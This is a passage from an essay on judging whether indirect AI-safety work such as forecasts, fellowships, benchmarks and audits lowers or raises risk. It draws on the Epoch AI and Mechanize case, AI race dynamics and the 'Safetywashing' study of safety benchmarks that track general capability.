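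Many officials seem to give this distinction too little weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 162 of the 526 eligible people, including policymakers, aid staff and researchers, at workshops run by two development banks. They randomly varied the results people saw and the confidence intervals around them. Participants changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse, and paid too little attention to how precise it was. They also ended up too confident, with 95% ranges 31% narrower than they should have been.

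The Brazilian officials showed no such preference for good news, so that bias may not be universal. But they too paid less attention to sample size than they should have according to the model. Such neglect is a particular problem for research on AI risk, where the honest range around an estimate is often very wide. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, but a forecast of an unprecedented event has no comparable sample size to report.

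Stronger methods may not make research more persuasive either. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. A think tank that pays for a randomised trial may therefore get a more reliable answer but be no more likely to persuade its audience.

### From a changed decision to a changed risk

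A think tank could try the mayors' experiment on AI policy. For instance, if it had time to brief 200 state legislators, it could choose them at random from a list of 400 and count how many in each half sponsor or amend an AI bill in the next session. If the briefings raised that share from 10% to 20%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Briefed legislators might influence the others, which could make the effect look smaller. This approach wouldn't work for the companies that train the most capable models, because there are only a handful of them. Vivalt's planned trial of how forecasts affect decisions could provide evidence on another kind of indirect research.

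If the briefings worked, the think tank would know that it had changed legislators' behaviour, but not whether the bills made anyone safer. Hjort and colleagues could also estimate the effect of the mayors' session on tax compliance, because earlier trials had measured what reminder letters do. In Peru, letters raised compliance by 10%. If Brazil is similar, for every 100 mayors who attend the session, about ten more towns send letters and each can expect roughly that improvement. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a law requiring audits of AI models reduces the chance of catastrophe.

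Fellowships have the same problem. The auditor counts full-time safety work as a success, which would include a job improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though people disagree about how that technique affects safety. Evaluators should therefore record what kind of work people do, including how many in each group end up making AI systems more capable. A comparison that can detect a fellowship's effect on safety careers can also detect whether it sends more people into capabilities work.

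## Evidence that indirect work can increase risk

In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, and launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job. Funders who fear an AI catastrophe had helped pay for their earlier work. If Mechanize speeds up AI, some of that money may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Indirect work might also encourage a race, help unsafe products reach the market sooner, or let companies present general progress as progress in safety.

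### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI collects data on AI models and chips, builds benchmarks and publishes most of what it finds. It expects people to make better decisions about AI, on average, if they know more about it. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, and calls the organisation "decidedly neutral" on whether that is good for society. Coefficient Giving had given Epoch $13.3 million by the end of March 2025, according to Epoch's *Our funding*.

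Mechanize builds practice tasks for AI models that write software. Each task has an instruction, some working code and a grader that checks whether the model did the job. An engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair and hard to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). This work is close to Epoch's benchmark-building, because a company can use the same task to measure a model or train it.

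*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported heavy criticism of Mechanize's launch. Some people who worry about AI risk thought that safety money had paid to train people to make AI more dangerous. Defenders replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation and that Mechanize's founders had openly rejected the main arguments for AI risk. Epoch's director added that he had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. These replies matter if the complaint is that somebody misled the donors, but the risk could have increased even if everyone was honest.

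Later events undercut another defence, that start-ups with wild ambitions usually fail and so one more would hardly matter. By August 2026 Google was in talks worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. The deal went through, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded both Epoch and Mechanize, now works at Google DeepMind with more than ten of Mechanize's engineers, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026).

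The size of the deal shows that Google expected the team to be useful, but not how much the team will speed up AI progress. Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. If the new staff only help it catch up, the best models may improve no faster than before, but the race would be closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race makes the leader cut its precautions.

It is also unclear how much of this would have happened without Epoch. People with these skills could have joined an AI company years earlier, so Epoch may have delayed them. Or Epoch may have given them the experience and reputation that made Mechanize possible. An investigator could ask what other jobs they had been considering, and whether Mechanize reused anything they had built at Epoch. Sevilla writes that when staff want to make money from such work, Epoch might negotiate a deal at a fair price, so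 there should be a contract for any reuse.

Another member of Epoch's founding team, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start the safety organisation Apollo Research. Anyone who credits Epoch with Apollo should also hold it responsible for Mechanize, though Hobbhahn gives much of the credit for Apollo to MATS.

Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving, still gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026, more than all its grants to Epoch from 2022 to April 2025 combined. This is some evidence that a funder with access to private information thinks the benefits of Epoch's work outweigh the harm, but the funder was also judging its own earlier decisions. Epoch has financial interests too, since it has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and investment firms, and keeps part of its money in AI and chip shares. It says gains on those shares would give it more to spend when its work matters most.

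### When trained people join the race

Mechanize is a small example of a much older worry, that work meant to reduce risk can increase it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI saying they would put safety first, and 80,000 Hours has long recommended that talented engineers work at Anthropic. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Its defenders think that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one, and that safety researchers need access to the best models.

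According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned that year wrote that people at Anthropic know how serious the dangers are but are "locked in a race" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. This is one departing researcher's view, and other staff may disagree. If he is right, teaching people about catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily make them slow down, and may even give them a reason to hurry.

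An alumni survey could easily miss this problem. A fellow who joins a company's safety team counts as a success, even if the fellow's main effect is to help the company release its next model sooner. Surveys can at least count clearer cases, such as fellows who go on to make AI more capable. Suppose a programme adds 20 people to safety work and four to capabilities work. It does harm overall if each of the four raises risk more than five times as much as each of the 20 lowers it. One more engineer probably makes little difference in a large industry, but the Mechanize deal suggests that a few specialists can be worth a lot to a company that is behind.

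### Forecasts that tell people to hurry

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. He argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, that AI companies should guard their secrets much better, and that the government would end up running its own AI project. He also warned that nobody yet knew how to control such systems reliably.

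A reader could take this as a reason to hurry or to be careful. Critics fear that the case for hurrying spread more widely, since it appeals to investors and to officials who worry about China.

The clearest evidence of the essays' influence comes from investors. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name as the essays, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its backers plainly acted on his view of AI. But a fund that buys existing shares gives the companies no new money directly, and companies were already planning very large data centres. News of a possible $100 billion project by Microsoft and OpenAI came out in March 2024, three months before the essays.

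The evidence about government is weaker. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. The recommendation came after Aschenbrenner's essays and resembles his proposal. However, the commission exists to warn Congress about China, and plenty of people had already compared AI with the atomic bomb, so it might have made the recommendation anyway. To show that the essays influenced it, an investigator would need something like an early draft without the proposal and a note from a commissioner who had just read them. Even that would explain only the recommendation, which Congress would still have had to act on.

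Epoch played a part too, because Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both relied heavily on its data, though its director disagrees with both forecasts. In the discussion of Epoch's 2022 launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, a commenter worried that research on AI trends could get people excited about building larger models, and pointed out that The Economist had covered Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". The reply was that companies already had huge incentives to build them. Epoch had also dropped projects or edited out information at least three times to avoid drawing attention to something.

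A grantmaker who later supported Epoch reached a similar conclusion in Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*. The grantmaker worried that good data would persuade more people to race, or show companies that they were losing, but guessed that the effect was small. Many people already believed that AI was a big deal, and the leading companies were better informed than most, so they had less to learn from Epoch's work. This is a sensible defence of recent work, but it is less useful for defending the earliest forecasts, because a forecast is most able to start a race when few people believe it yet.

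The grantmaker also mentioned the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. Better information would have weakened the case for building more missiles. Accurate figures could similarly calm an AI developer that wrongly thinks it is behind. But they could also alarm one that wrongly thinks it is far ahead.

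One sign of influence that encouraged the grantmaker was that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had used Epoch's graphs in a slide deck. This shows that Epoch's work has reach, but whether that was good depends on what the slides were for. If they helped persuade shareholders to pay for more data centres, a critic could use the same fact against Epoch.

These forecasts clearly reached people with the power to speed up AI, but the evidence that they led those people to do so is much weaker, partly because so much investment was already coming.

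### Moving the release date

Critch points out that companies have strong reasons to pay for robustness research themselves, because they can't sell products that keep breaking. In his view, a company releases a product once it is reliable enough, so better research leads to an earlier release of a product about as reliable as it would have been anyway. He concludes that such research does little directly to prevent extinction, but not that people should fear it or stop discussing it.

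A commenter replied that companies care about several qualities at once. Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by one point a month, and research then adds 10 points to reliability at the start:

| When the company releases the product | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 50 (Critch) | Month 50, with reliability of 50 | Month 40, with reliability of 50 |
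| When reliability and speed add up to 100 (the reply) | Month 50, with reliability of 50 | Month 45, with reliability of 55 |

Under the second rule, the research makes the product safer and gets it released earlier. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he was comfortable treating it as the only factor. Chatbots are a counterexample, since companies have sold them to hundreds of millions of people while knowing they make things up. But he may be closer to the truth for products such as self-driving cars, where one failure can kill someone.

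The argument is about technical research, but it applies to indirect work too. For example, a policy group might design an audit that customers and regulators trust. The audit makes AI safer if companies fix serious problems to pass it, but if they would have passed anyway, its main effect may be that hospitals and armies buy AI sooner.

Fixing small, visible faults leads to a worse outcome if they have little to do with the dangerous ones. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injures children. If engineers fix that fault, the robot could go on sale with a hidden one that appears only when millions are in use. The repair would have removed the warning that was keeping the robot off the market. If the two faults have a common cause, fixing the visible one probably reduces the hidden danger as well. The company's incentives won't solve this problem, because it bears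 only part of the harm from a catastrophe and so will accept more risk than everyone else would.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier release. They thought this was mostly a problem for the future, because in 2022 many companies clearly had no credible safety effort. The objection deserves more attention now that leading companies publish safety policies and pay for outside tests.

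### Safety or just better AI?

Hendrycks and Mazeika also proposed a test for safety research that might really be general AI progress. A researcher measures how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy at recognising pictures. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and general ability. The most cautious researchers should look for methods that barely affect general ability.

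Suppose an ordinary model scores 70 for ability and 60 for safety, and ordinary models that score 80 for ability typically score 73 for safety.

| | Ability | Safety | Safety compared with ordinary models of equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| With method B | 70 | 68 | +8 |
| With method C | 80 | 72 | −1 |

Method C produces the highest safety score, but the resulting model is slightly less safe than other models of the same ability. Method B is the better safety research.

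Pursuing some popular safety goals can also make models more capable. People prefer clever answers, so training a model on their preferences can make it generally more capable. A model can become more truthful by learning more facts, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working instead on honesty and on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Conversely, training on more general data can make a model harder to fool, even if nobody was trying to make it safer.

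One objection is that researchers need more capable models before they can study some long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that other people will build the capable models anyway. This answer is convincing for most researchers, but less so for a safety team at a company whose decisions affect when those models arrive.

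Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied a similar idea to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

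Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. More capable models generally did better on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, so a company could improve those scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety. Capability was less closely related to some measures of bias and of resistance to deliberate attack. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

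These results describe the models of 2024, and the correlations could change with new training methods. Safety work can also make a real difference even when the correlation is high. If the correlation is 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of the variation between models, and other factors account for 36%. A property that improves with capability can still matter. If larger models really are more honest, people benefit, even though a funder has less reason to pay for that improvement. The study best supports the conclusion that a higher score does not prove that safety research worked.

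The test is harder to apply to indirect work, because a forecast or a fellowship doesn't produce a model to measure. For example, FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, helped the public follow AI's progress and also gave at least one company a difficult target. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and, as of June 2025, was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch chooses projects whose main purpose is to improve public understanding, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is based on a project's effects, including unintended ones.

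### Why the sign is harder to establish

An investigator can show that indirect work had an effect by finding one decision it changed, but showing that the effect was good requires adding up all the important consequences, including those that raise risk. Suppose a forecasting project is estimated to lower risk by 10 units through better preparation and raise it by 9 through faster investment, with a standard error of 3 on each estimate. Both effects are clearly real, but the estimated net benefit is 1 unit, with a standard error of 4.2 if the errors are independent. There is therefore only about a 59% chance that the project did more good than harm.

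People can also agree on every consequence of a piece of work and disagree about whether it does more good than harm. Mechanize's founders believe that automating work quickly will make everyone much richer and that the danger is small. Someone who disagrees would consider the same speedup harmful. The dispute over chip export controls is similar, because the controls may have slowed China's AI companies while speeding up the country's efforts to make its own chips.

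Some observations should still move a fair judge, whatever the judge believed at first:

| Possible harm | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI | A programme's alumni join AI companies' capabilities teams more often than near-miss applicants do | They had already accepted similar jobs before the programme began |
| Encouraging a race | Minutes show a company bringing forward a launch because of a forecast | Its plans were the same before the forecast, or the minutes show it delaying a launch |
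| Making release easier | After a new safety method, products come out sooner with as many serious incidents per user | Release dates hardly change and serious incidents become rarer |
| Mislabelling progress | Safety scores rise only as much as general ability would predict | Models of equal ability become safer |

Visible cases can make indirect work look more or less harmful than it is. Mechanize announced its plans, but a student who leaves a safety programme for a capabilities team may never attract attention. Benefits can also go unnoticed, as when a manager reads a forecast and postpones a launch that nobody outside the company knew about. A list of where all of Epoch's former staff went would be more informative than the stories of Apollo and Mechanize.
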